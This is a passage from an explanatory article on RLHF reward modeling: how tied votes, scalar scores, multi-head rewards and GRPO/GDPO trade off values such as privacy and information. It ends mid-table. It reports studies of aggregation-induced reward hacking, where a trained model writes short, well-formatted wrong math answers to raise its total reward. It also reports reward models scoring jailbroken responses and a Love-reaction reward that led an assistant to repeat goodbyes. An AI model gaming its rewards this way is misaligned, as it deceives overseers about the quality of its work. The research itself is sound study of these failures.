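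Ties are common when people are allowed to report them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median share of ties was 11.4 percent, and a tenth of the pairs had more than 22.9 percent. For closely matched models, where the winner took at most 60 percent of the decisive votes, the median was 21.1 percent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. They chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments, or 18 percent. These figures don't show how many of the ties were conflicts.

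Lee discards ties in the main analysis because a tie doesn't favor either model. When Lee instead counts each tie as half a vote for both sides, the winning model's lead shrinks in close contests, and detecting a difference takes more votes. Ties are nearly useless for Lee's purpose, which is to find out which model people prefer overall. Undecided answers do speed up learning when the goal is to find out how a person weighs her values, as it is for Flanigan and Si, because a near balance is good evidence of those weights.

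Some platforms divide undecided votes further. BigCodeArena, where people judge computer code written by AI, offers both "Tie" and "Both Bad". This separates two good programs from two poor ones, but a voter torn between a fast program and a readable one would need another option, such as "cannot compare". In kidney-allocation experiments that McElfresh and colleagues published in 2021, participants often used an explicit option for indecision. Distinguishing conflict from indifference made almost no difference to the speed of learning in Flanigan and Si's simulations, so the case for separate buttons depends on how developers use the votes. A developer can let the assistant pick either response when people don't care, and have it ask the user or explain the choice when they are torn.

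When each question covers one value, the labeler never has to weigh information against privacy. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) also recommends dividing annotation by dimension, but its reason is that annotators can play three roles. They may extend the designers' judgment to new cases, supply evidence about a fact or a community's views, or exercise authority as a representative sample of the public. Annotators who judge whether a response reveals a home address are answering a question of fact, so developers can reasonably treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. How much exposure a journalist's request can justify is closer to a question for representatives of the public, and on Coyne's account developers should not expect annotators to agree about it.

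Asking labelers about each value separately has two limits. First, if they only pick the better response on each value, a grave conflict and a trivial one produce the same entries, as the table shows, so labelers also have to say how large each difference is. Second, someone still has to combine the answers. If no labeler compares the full profile with the refusal as a whole, the developer decides that trade-off by choosing the weights, without any labeler having judged it.

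### Repeat answers and small improvements

People may reverse a choice even when they are able to compare the options. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a recent paper, had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of them, or 68.0 percent. Agreement was 73.9 percent where the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6 percent where it had been "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. The paper nevertheless used only the strong preferences to train and test its reward model, which left 291 of the 821 judgments.

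A scalar model can account for the overall figure without any incomparability. Suppose a labeler prefers one response but picks it only 80 percent of the time because her attention varies. In the Bradley-Terry model, that rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4. If she judges the pair twice, she will pick the preferred response both times with probability 0.64 and reject it both times with probability 0.04, so her answers will agree 68 percent of the time. Labelers might also have changed their minds in the three days between sessions. Flanigan and Si add that people who care about a pattern of decisions can look inconsistent when asked about one case at a time.

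Consistent answers do not prove that options are comparable, either. Someone who always settles hard cases in favor of privacy, or of the person most like herself, will answer consistently but may still be torn. Repeating a question therefore measures how reliable an answer is, but gives little evidence about whether the answer reflects a preference.

The small-improvement argument suggests a better test. A collector could ask the editor to compare the full profile with the plain refusal, then with the refusal that explains how to seek comment. If the profile and the plain refusal were exactly tied, the added explanation should break the tie. The collector could also ask her to compare the two refusals, to check that she notices the improvement.

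In Flanigan and Si's model, this would work if the improvement were large enough for the labeler to notice but too small to resolve her conflict. Suppose the explanation raises the refusal's information score from 1 to 3, which adds 0.10 after weighting. She notices the improvement because it is above her threshold of 0.05, but she remains in conflict between the refusal and the full profile, with the evidence now at 0.45 to 0.35. If the more informative of the two similar drafts is improved by the same amount, the evidence goes from 0.02 on each side to 0.12 against 0.02, and she prefers the improved draft. She would not notice an improvement worth less than 0.05, and one worth 0.18 or more would resolve the conflict. The collector has to find a size between these limits, which may differ from one labeler to the next and may leave no workable range for someone who notices only large differences.

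Three comparisons cost more than one, so a developer would probably use the test only on a sample of undecided pairs, chosen from requests where a wrong answer could do serious harm. If labelers still had no preference, that would rule out a tie, but it wouldn't show which of the philosophers' explanations is right. Labelers who tire of the extra comparisons may also report no preference just to finish.

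## Fitting one score and reading the exchange rate it implies

The developer then fits a score that predicts the comparisons. Fitting also sets an exchange rate between values, such as how much added information makes up for losing one point of privacy. No labeler has to state this rate or even have one in mind, because it follows from how often labelers prefer each kind of response.

### Deriving the rate from two win rates

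Suppose the score is a times information plus b times privacy, and the developer knows two things about the labelers' choices:

1. If two responses are equally private and one is a point more informative, the more informative one wins 62 percent of comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, a difference in score equals the log-odds of winning, so a = ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49.
2. A response that is three points more informative but one point less private also wins 62 percent. So 3a − b is about 0.49 too, which makes b about 0.98.

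Since b is twice a, one point of privacy is worth two points of information. The labelers compared responses that were at most one privacy point apart, but the formula applies the same rate to the journalist's three responses, where the gaps are much larger:

| Response | From information | From privacy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full profile | 4.9 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| B: public facts | 2.4 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
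| C: refusal | 0.5 | 9.8 | 10.3 |

The score predicts that the refusal would beat the public facts in 95 percent of comparisons and the full profile in 99 percent, but nobody made either comparison. Labelers may care more about the first detail that leaks than about the fifth, or the other way round, and two win rates for small differences can't show which.

The rate also depends on which labelers guess, and when. If carelessness halves both log-odds, a and b shrink together and the rate stays at two. But suppose labelers guess more often only on the harder choice, so that the informative response wins 55 percent of those comparisons instead of 62. Then b rises to about 1.27 and a point of privacy is worth 2.6 points of information, so the extra guessing looks like greater concern for privacy.

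*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the assumption that every preference can be quantified to Jeremy Bentham, who held that everything in life could be weighed, and to Frank Ramsey's work on probability. It notes that RLHF took its optimization methods from control theory, where engineers pursue well-defined goals such as using the least energy. It also mentions a minority of economists who think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. A labeler who picks the full profile out of curiosity may wish she were less curious, but her pick counts the same whether or not she does.

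### When the score is a neural network

A real reward model is a neural network that takes the request and the response as input and outputs a score r, rather than multiplying two ratings by fixed weights. Its exchange rate at any response is the gain in score from slightly more privacy divided by the gain from slightly more information, or (∂r/∂privacy)/(∂r/∂information). This rate exists wherever the score varies smoothly with both qualities and rises with information.

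The rate can now change with the context. A network might give privacy a high weight for a private person's home address and a low weight for the address of a senator's office. The rate can also change with how much privacy is left. If the score is information + 5 × ln(privacy), the rate is 5 divided by the privacy rating, so a point of privacy is worth five points of information at a rating of 1, one point at a rating of 5, and half a point at a rating of 10. The full profile scores 10.0, the refusal 12.5 and the compromise of giving only the public facts 13.0, so the compromise ranks first.

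This flexibility answers the complaint that a scalar reward must trade values at one fixed exchange rate. But the network still has an exchange rate for every response, so the objection to having any rate at all remains.

A developer can at least estimate the exchange rate. She can add one fact to a response and record the change in score, then remove one personal detail from the original response and record that change. Dividing the second change by the first approximates the local rate, in facts per detail. Repeating this over many requests needs no new labels, and it could expose rates that nobody would defend, such as one that gives less weight to the privacy of people with foreign names.

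### Labelers who weigh the values differently

A win rate of 62 percent may mean that every labeler leans slightly one way, or that 62 percent of labelers are sure of one answer and 38 percent are sure of the other. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the second kind of case. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a labeler's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who she is or which value she had in mind.

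With hidden context, the fitted score provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average share of comparisons a response wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a model that can give each response any score.

Suppose 60 labelers rank the full profile first, the public facts second and the refusal last, while 40 rank the public facts first, the refusal second and the profile last:

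| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full profile | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.00 |
| B: public facts | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C: refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

At the best fit, the model predicts the same total number of wins for each response as that response actually had. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the scores have to follow the order of the averages.

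The public facts score highest even though most labelers prefer the full profile to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. The person profiled might welcome the result, but the protection it gives them is fragile. If the developer leaves refusals out of the data, only the 60-to-40 comparison remains and the full profile wins. The 60 labelers could also make it win by falsely claiming to prefer the refusal to the public facts. The averages would then be 60 percent for the profile, 40 for the public facts and 50 for the refusal.

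Voting theory fits RLHF only loosely. Dai and Fleisig (2024), cited in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, caution that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a vast range of related responses and changes as developers collect data. A real network also can't score each response independently, so the Borda result describes a tendency of reward models, not their exact behavior.

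Comparisons also leave out how much each person has at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80 percent of users lose 1 point of utility when the assistant mentions the grant and 20 percent gain 50, mentioning it raises average utility by 9.2 points but wins only a fifth of the comparisons, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover average utility. The fitted ranking matches average utility if hidden context affects the utility of every response in the same way, but this is unlikely when one response endangers a few people and merely interests the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving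 full weight to the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

### A distribution of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores instead of one. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is then

P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

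where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread stands for disagreement that would remain however much data the developer collected. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise treats a reward as a distribution and derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case.

To test the idea, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set in which half the labels record which response was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both together without revealing which label was which. They then checked how often each model gave a higher score to a "jailbroken" response, one in which a prompt had tricked an assistant into complying with a harmful request, than to a safe one:

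| Reward model | Prefers the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, all labels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, all labels, cautious rule | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious rule ranks each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution. It fails about half as often as the single score trained on the same labels, but its accuracy is two points lower. The distributions also showed that the labels followed mixed standards. In this version, the text explained 63 and 53 percent of the variation in scores for the two halves separately, but only 41 percent for the combined set. These tests covered only reward models, so they don't show how an assistant trained on the cautious score would behave.

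The cautious rule also has an exchange rate. If scores follow a bell curve, the rule uses μ − 2.33σ, so it gives up 2.33 points of average score to avoid one point of disagreement, measured as standard deviation. If the full profile has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, and the public facts have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, their scores are about −1.0 and 3.8. That result seems sensible, but the spread doesn't identify which values are in conflict, and equally sharp disagreement among labelers about tone would cause the same penalty.

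### Predicting preferences without a score

Another approach drops the score and predicts the winner of each pair directly. But the usual training methods sample responses from the policy and give each one an advantage, a number that measures how much better it did than some baseline. A positive advantage raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it. If a response is better on information and worse on privacy, some rule must still determine whether its probability goes up or down.

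*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a model that takes two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. Such a model can represent cycles, in which people on the whole prefer response 2 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 2. The training goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

They illustrate the difference with three groups of people. Each group has one firm preference, which forms one link of that cycle, and is indifferent about the other two pairs. If the group that prefers response 2 to 1 makes up 31.3 percent of people and the others 34.3 percent each, a policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward always gives response 1. If that group is instead slightly larger than the others, the policy always gives response 2. The equilibrium policy barely changes between the two cases.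 In the first, it gives responses 1 and 2 about 34.3 percent of the time each and response 3 about 31.3 percent.

Munos and colleagues consider the mixture a better match for diverse preferences. They are probably right for questions of taste, but a mixture is a poor way to handle a home address, because an assistant that reveals it only a third of the time still makes it public. The equilibrium is also not always a mixture. With the 60 and 40 labelers described earlier, the full profile beats both alternatives, so the equilibrium policy always publishes it, while the Borda ranking would choose the public facts.

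The update again uses a single number. It takes the probability that a response beats a rival, subtracts one half and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and multiplies the adjustment for that response by the result. For a response that wins 62 percent of the time, the multiplier is 0.12 before the penalty. The 62 percent already combines privacy and information before the update, and a prediction of 50 percent could mean either conflict or indifference. In a test on text summaries, with another language model as judge, the best equilibrium method beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8 percent of comparisons. Munos and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish that their approach is superior, because the two methods relied on different learned models.

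Comparing every pair takes more computation as the number of responses grows. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduces this computation by giving each response a list of numbers once and calculating all the comparisons from those lists. In the simplest case, each response is like an arrow on a clock face, and it beats any response whose arrow is less than half a turn behind its own. Three evenly spaced arrows therefore form a cycle. On data built to contain cycles, the paper's model predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50 and 63 percent right. On a standard test of reward models, the advantage was 7.4 points for a small network and 1.3 for a larger one, so the cycles in everyday data may not matter much.

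For training, Zhang and colleagues give each response one number, the average of its log-odds of beating each of the other samples. This is close to a Borda count, which averages win rates instead. In a perfectly even cycle of three responses, each beats one rival and loses to the other by the same amount, so all three averages are zero. The cycle that the model predicts so well then has no effect on training.

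*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the dimensions of such a model separate for longer. The method samples eight responses, computes an advantage on each dimension, rescales the advantages to the same spread, and then adds them up with weights that depend on the request. With three dimensions, the trained model won 56.5 percent of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark that corrects for length, compared with 44.2 percent for one dimension and 41.9 percent for a Bradley-Terry reward. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, and all the results come from one starting model.

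Keeping the dimensions apart helped performance, but the final sum still lets a gain on one make up for a loss on another. Rescaling also makes the exchange rate depend on which other drafts the policy happened to write. Suppose two of the dimensions were information and privacy, with equal weights. If eight drafts differ in information by a standard deviation of 2 and in privacy by only 0.1, rescaling makes a point of privacy worth 20 points of information. In a group where both standard deviations are 3, the rate is one to one. Umer and colleagues also add a controller that lowers the weight of any dimension that starts to dominate, so the rate also changes during training. And since the model learns its dimensions from the data, privacy may not be among them.

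### Judges with written principles

A developer could instead write the principles down and have a language model apply them. In the common arrangement described in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods (Wu, 2025), an AI judge compares responses in place of human labelers, and developers train an ordinary scalar reward model on its choices. The fitted score still has an exchange rate, for the same reason as before, even if the principles are explicit. Some judges write a critique instead of picking a winner. Wu notes that critiques are more expressive than scores but may need further processing before a training algorithm can use them, and a critique may also end in a rating such as 3 out of 5.

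Rubrics go further by making the judge give a verdict on each criterion. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, use an unmodified language model as the judge and give it general instructions for writing criteria. The judge then handles each pair of responses in four steps:

1. It lists the important differences between the two responses.
2. It writes criteria that fit those differences and gives each one a weight.
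3. It rates the first response against the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better).
4. Ordinary code, outside the judge, takes the weighted average of the ratings.

Suppose the judge compares the full profile with the public facts and gives information a weight of 1 and privacy a weight of 2. The profile gets 2 on information and −2 on privacy, for a weighted average of (2 − 4)/3, or −0.67. During training, Jia and colleagues compare each response with one reference response, add γ points for every automatic check it passes, such as a length limit, and subtract γ for every one it fails. They call the result the "final scalar reward". With one check and γ below 2, a response that fails can still outscore one that passes if its ratings are good enough.

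The weights and verdicts can now be inspected, which is an improvement over a score that nobody can break down. A privacy lawyer could read the rubric and object that 2 is too low. She might also notice that the ratings stop at −2, so revealing a home address may lower the score no more than revealing a phone number. But the judge writes new weights for each pair, and no person approves each set. Jia and colleagues also used an automated search to refine the general instructions, looking for the wording that best predicted about 2,000 human preferences, so the instructions can still reflect the labelers' unstated trade-offs.

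Replacing a scalar reward model with this system raised a trained assistant's average score on five benchmarks from 68.4 to 71.3, although its score on one, a test of emotional intelligence, fell by a point. The average was 69.4 with a version of the rubrics that scored each response alone, which suggests that much of the gain came from comparing responses in pairs. None of the benchmarks measures whether the assistant protects a right.

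### Asking one overall question

If all of these methods end up with a single number, perhaps the developer should accept that and change the question labelers answer. Chang's view that every comparison needs a covering consideration suggests how. Labelers could say which response a responsible newsroom assistant should give, instead of rating information and privacy. The score would then measure how well a response meets that standard, and no one would have to claim that privacy and information share a unit.

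The proposal has strengths. A helpfulness rating of 3 and a harmlessness rating of 2 don't determine what to do, and a formula for combining them may fail on requests its designer never considered. A labeler who judges the whole response can consider that the subject is in hiding, or that the address is already on a campaign website. The jailbreak experiment also gives some indirect support, because much of the trouble there came from mixing answers to two different questions. Asking one question that everybody understood the same way would remove that source of hidden context.

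But labelers may understand the standard differently. One may think a responsible newsroom protects strangers, another that it publishes what it knows. Their disagreement again becomes hidden context, and the Borda count settles it. The overall question also keeps the exchange rate and makes it harder to see. The two win rates that gave privacy twice the weight of information could equally have come from answers to a question about responsible journalism. And the editor who cannot rank the full profile against the refusal may still be unable to when the question names a standard.

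The overall judgment is still worth collecting alongside ratings of each value. If the same labelers gave both for a sample of the pairs, the developer could estimate the exchange rate implied by their overall choices and show it to people who could object to it.

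## Training separate reward heads and adding them up

Developers can also use ratings of each value to train the reward model itself. The model then gives each response separate scores for values such as helpfulness, honesty and safety. Each score comes from its own output layer, called a reward head, and the heads usually share the rest of the network. But the common training methods need one number per response, so most systems combine the scores before the assistant learns from them. The rule for combining them determines how much of a gain in one value makes up for a loss in another.

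### Nineteen heads and a gate

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024 that researchers still use, shows how the parts fit together. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it from data sets that rate each response on separate qualities, for example from 1 to 5. Developers often turn such ratings into pairs of chosen and rejected responses. This discards information, since a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. ArmoRM keeps the ratings and computes a score in four steps:

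1. A language model with 8 billion parameters reads the request and the response and produces a long list of numbers, called features. It had already served as an ordinary scalar reward model, and Wang and colleagues left it unchanged.
2. Each of 19 heads multiplies the features by its own set of weights and adds up the results. Wang and colleagues fitted these weights to ratings of helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and other qualities.
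3. A small network called the gate reads only the request and gives every head a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.
4. The final score is the weighted sum of the heads' scores.

The gate varies the weights by prompt because fixed weights are too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a request invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with algebra. Rather than set these weights by hand, Wang and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry formula on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The heads learn from ratings of each quality, but the relative weights of those qualities still come from overall choices.

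For any one request, the gate's weights are fixed, so the heads and the gate together are equivalent to a single head, because a weighted sum of weighted sums of the features is itself a weighted sum of the features. The exchange rate between two heads is also the same for every response to that request. Because the input to ArmoRM's gate doesn't include the response, the gate can't make privacy more valuable when a response has little of it, as a scalar network can.

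Although the qualities were labeled separately, most of their scores were highly correlated with verbosity, and a sum with no negative weights can't cancel a bias that the heads share. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score. They chose the multiple so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference data set. A privacy head could have a similar flaw, such as rewarding any short refusal, so developers need to test what a head measures before relying on its name.

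ArmoRM predicted preferences better than the scalar model that supplied its network. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and the scalar model 83.6. A reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. On the safety questions, ArmoRM scored 92.2 and the scalar model 87.8. But ArmoRM's heads and gate had their own training data, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from keeping the qualities separate.

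The heads also let a developer see why a response scored well. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a developer who sees that 40 percent of a score comes from helpfulness and 60 percent from length can spot a length bias that the total alone wouldn't show. Single-score and multi-head models also seem to differ internally. *reward-lens* (2026) measured how far through the layers half of the final score gap between two responses had appeared. In a single-score model, that point came about 90 percent of the way through for every quality, while in ArmoRM it came earlier and varied much more from pair to pair. *reward-lens* attributes this to the multiple heads and the gate, but the two models also start from different versions of Llama, so the cause is uncertain.

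Other researchers can use the heads without the gate. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) combined pairs of heads with equal weights to create preferences for training, then measured the trained models on five heads, three of which were not used in training. The extra heads are useful for evaluating models even when the training signal is a single number.

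### Separate models for separate goals

A year before ArmoRM, Meta trained two complete reward models for its Llama 2 chat assistants, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that the two goals sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for one model to do well on both. Annotators also used separate guidelines for each goal, so detailed instructions for making a bomb could be rated both helpful and unsafe.

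On pairs where annotators found one response significantly better, the models' accuracy was:

| Reward model | Safety comparisons | Helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 94.3% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness model | 89.9% | 80.7% |

Each model predicted judgments on its own subject better than the other model did. The gap was large for helpfulness but small for safety, perhaps because the helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons.

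Meta had already settled some conflicts when it prepared the data. Annotators labeled the responses in the safety set as safe or unsafe, and Meta left out every pair in which they had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer safer responses. This policy is defensible for requests for bomb instructions. But for a journalist's request, it would remove the cases in which an annotator thought the information was worth some risk to privacy, so the safety model could not learn from them.

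Meta later added a third reward model, which predicts whether a user will react to a response with a heart emoji, called a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which each reward model has its own set of prompts. The safety model, for example, scores answers to hostile prompts, and the Love model scores answers to prompts from ordinary users. The system therefore doesn't add the three scores for any single response. The goals still trade off against each other because they shape the same assistant, and the weights control how strongly each one does so.

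Han and colleagues kept the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety and varied the weight for Love. They then compared three versions of the assistant with real users, with at least a million prompts for each version:

| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

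Only about 0.1 percent of responses receive a Love reaction, so the 28 percent increase amounts to about 28 more Love reactions per 100,000 responses. Users often give them to friendly farewells, and the version with the highest weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to people who were still talking. Safety scores fell in both new versions.

Keeping the prompts apart can also leave the Love model's mistakes uncorrected. It tended to penalize refusals even when refusing was right, and Han and colleagues relied on the safety prompts to correct for this. If a request for a stranger's address turned up among the ordinary prompts, only the Love model would score the answer, so a correct refusal could be penalized. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding Love only where the helpfulness score is already high, which would replace the mixture with a limit on when Love counts.

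### Different profiles with the same total

When developers add up the scores for each response, very different responses can receive the same reward. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mathematics with three rewards, for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. With equal weights, a correct answer with bad formatting (1,0,0) and a wrong answer in the right format (0,1,0) both get a total of 1, so training treats them alike.

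The same thing happens with the three responses to the journalist. With equal weights, the full profile (10 for information and 1 for privacy) and the refusal (1 and 10) both total 11, and the public facts (5 and 5) total 10. The sum therefore ties the two responses that the editor could not rank and did not consider equal. It also ranks the public facts last, although she preferred that compromise to the full profile. The heads recorded how the responses differ, but adding the scores removes that difference before the assistant is trained.

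What happens next depends on the training algorithm. Many developers now use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. According to Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, GRPO saves memory because it doesn't need the critic, a second network that older methods train to estimate how good a typical response would be. Instead, the assistant writes several responses to the same request, and GRPO compares each one with the rest of the group:

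advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this formula can give a draft the same advantage whether it earns one reward or two. Suppose a group has two drafts and there are two yes-or-no rewards. If the first draft earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between the totals.

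Liu and colleagues propose a method called GDPO, which applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. It gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. A final step rescales the sums across the batch of requests, which keeps their size stable without changing their order.

A group of four drafts for the journalist shows more of the difference. Let a draft earn the information reward if it gives useful facts and the privacy reward if it reveals nothing private:

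| Draft | Information | Privacy | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| Full profile | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.63 |
| First refusal | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.37 |
| Second refusal | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.37 |

GRPO gives the full profile and the refusals the same advantage. GDPO gives the full profile a lower one because it penalizes the rarer failure more heavily, and only one draft in this group fails on privacy while two fail on information. The difference doesn't reflect anyone's decision that privacy matters more. If a second full profile replaced one of the refusals, the numbers would swap, with the remaining refusal getting −0.63 and both profiles getting −0.37. As in Umer and colleagues' method, the exchange rate depends on which other drafts the assistant happened to write.

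GDPO makes no difference in a group where the two values conflict completely. Suppose the assistant writes two full profiles and one refusal. All three totals are 1, so every GRPO advantage is zero. Under GDPO, each full profile gets 0.58 for information and −0.58 for privacy, and the refusal gets −1.15 and 1.15. With equal weights, these cancel when GDPO adds them. Liu and colleagues use rewards with this pattern as an example in which GDPO gives nonzero advantages, but with equal weights that is true of each reward separately and not of their sum.

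Even so, GDPO did better than GRPO in Liu and colleagues' tests on software tool use, math and coding. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, its accuracy was up to 6.3 percent higher. Some developers instead leave out the division by the standard deviation. This also distinguishes totals of 1 and 2, but it did not work as well as GDPO, and in the tool test the model failed to learn the required format.

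GDPO allows a different weight for each reward, but Liu and colleagues found that the weights often fail to produce the intended priority. If one reward is much easier to earn than the other, the model may optimize for the easy one even when its weight is low. They recommend giving the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold. If information counted only for responses with a privacy score of at least 5, the journalist's full profile would drop from 11 points to 1. The refusal would still score higher than the public facts, 11 to 10.

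### When the total rises and accuracy falls

Yuan and colleagues examined what happens when one reward is harder to earn than the others. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, on 10,000 math problems using GRPO with groups of eight drafts. A draft could earn up to 1 point each, weighted equally, for a correct final answer, for placing its reasoning and answer in the required blocks, and for staying within 2,800 tokens, or word pieces. Beyond that limit, the length reward fell gradually to zero at 3,000 tokens.

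Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the average accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted answers that were wrong. Yuan and colleagues found that its average accuracy on three sets of problems fell from 55.9 percent before training to 37.5 percent after.

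They call this aggregation-induced reward hacking, because each reward measures something worthwhile and the problem comes from adding them up. A short wrong answer in the right format earns 2 points, while a correct answer that is too long and in the wrong format earns 1. A short, correct and well-formatted answer would earn 3, but the model may stop producing any. If all problems were equally hard, a group of eight drafts would contain no correct answer about 9 percent of the time at the earlier accuracy and about 47 percent at the later one. When no draft is correct, they all get the same accuracy reward, so the model learns nothing from it.

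The size of the collapse depended on the algorithm and the model. Most of the loss disappeared when the same fixed weights were used with GDPO (52.5 percent average accuracy) or with PPO, an older algorithm with a critic (54.3 percent). DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, a weaker model, improved from 8.5 to 15.9 percent even with GRPO and fixed weights. The main results come from single training runs, so small differences between methods may not replicate, but a fall of 18 points is hard to attribute to chance.

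Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found a similar pattern with many more ways of combining rewards. They tested nine existing methods and one of their own on three small models, again using math problems and rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They counted a run as showing interference if one reward fell well below its peak while another rose. By this standard, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was the reward that fell in all 19. Eighteen of these runs used two closely related Qwen2.5 models, while a newer Qwen3 model usually improved on all three rewards.

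To check whether the other rewards were responsible, Lu and Jiang also trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5 percent accuracy, compared with 35.9 percent when they added the three rewards together, and its answers averaged about 505 tokens instead of 113. The model started at 2 percent, so the combined training did teach it to solve problems, but much less well than training on accuracy alone.

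They also derive a rule that predicts which rewards a small training step will improve. To a first approximation, the change in a reward r is

change in r ≈ η × Cov(r, s)

where s is the combined score, η is the size of the step, and Cov is the covariance across the responses the model currently writes, averaged over requests. A positive covariance means that responses with a high total also tend to score well on r. If it is negative, raising the total lowers r.

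Suppose the assistant gives each of the three responses to the journalist equally often. With equal weights, the covariance between the privacy score and the total is only about 0.1, so training hardly changes the average privacy score at first. If the developer doubles the weight on information, the totals become 21 for the full profile, 15 for the public facts and 12 for the refusal. The covariance falls to about −13.3, and the first training step lowers the average privacy score while raising the average total.

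The rule covers one step at a time and doesn't explain everything Lu and Jiang observed. In the math runs, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the total was almost never negative. On a summarization task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and lost most of their content, again with few negative covariances.

These studies mostly rewarded correctness, format, length and style, so they show how summed rewards behave but not what happens to rights such as privacy. Lu and Jiang's only safety reward came from a classifier that detects toxic language, and the model scored 0.999 on it before training, so there was almost nothing left to learn or lose. They measured helpfulness by word count. Yuan and colleagues leave safety, and rewards that conflict strongly, to future work. Privacy also might not suffer the way accuracy did. An assistant can protect privacy by refusing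 to answer, so the privacy reward could be easy to earn, and training could neglect useful information instead.

### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the weights as training proceeds. After each step, their method calculates three factors for every reward. The first is larger when the reward's average is below the others, the second when the reward is unstable, and the third when it has stopped improving. The method multiplies the factors and rescales the results so that the average weight is 1. The scores below are averages over the three sets of math problems, on a scale from 0 to 100:

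| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
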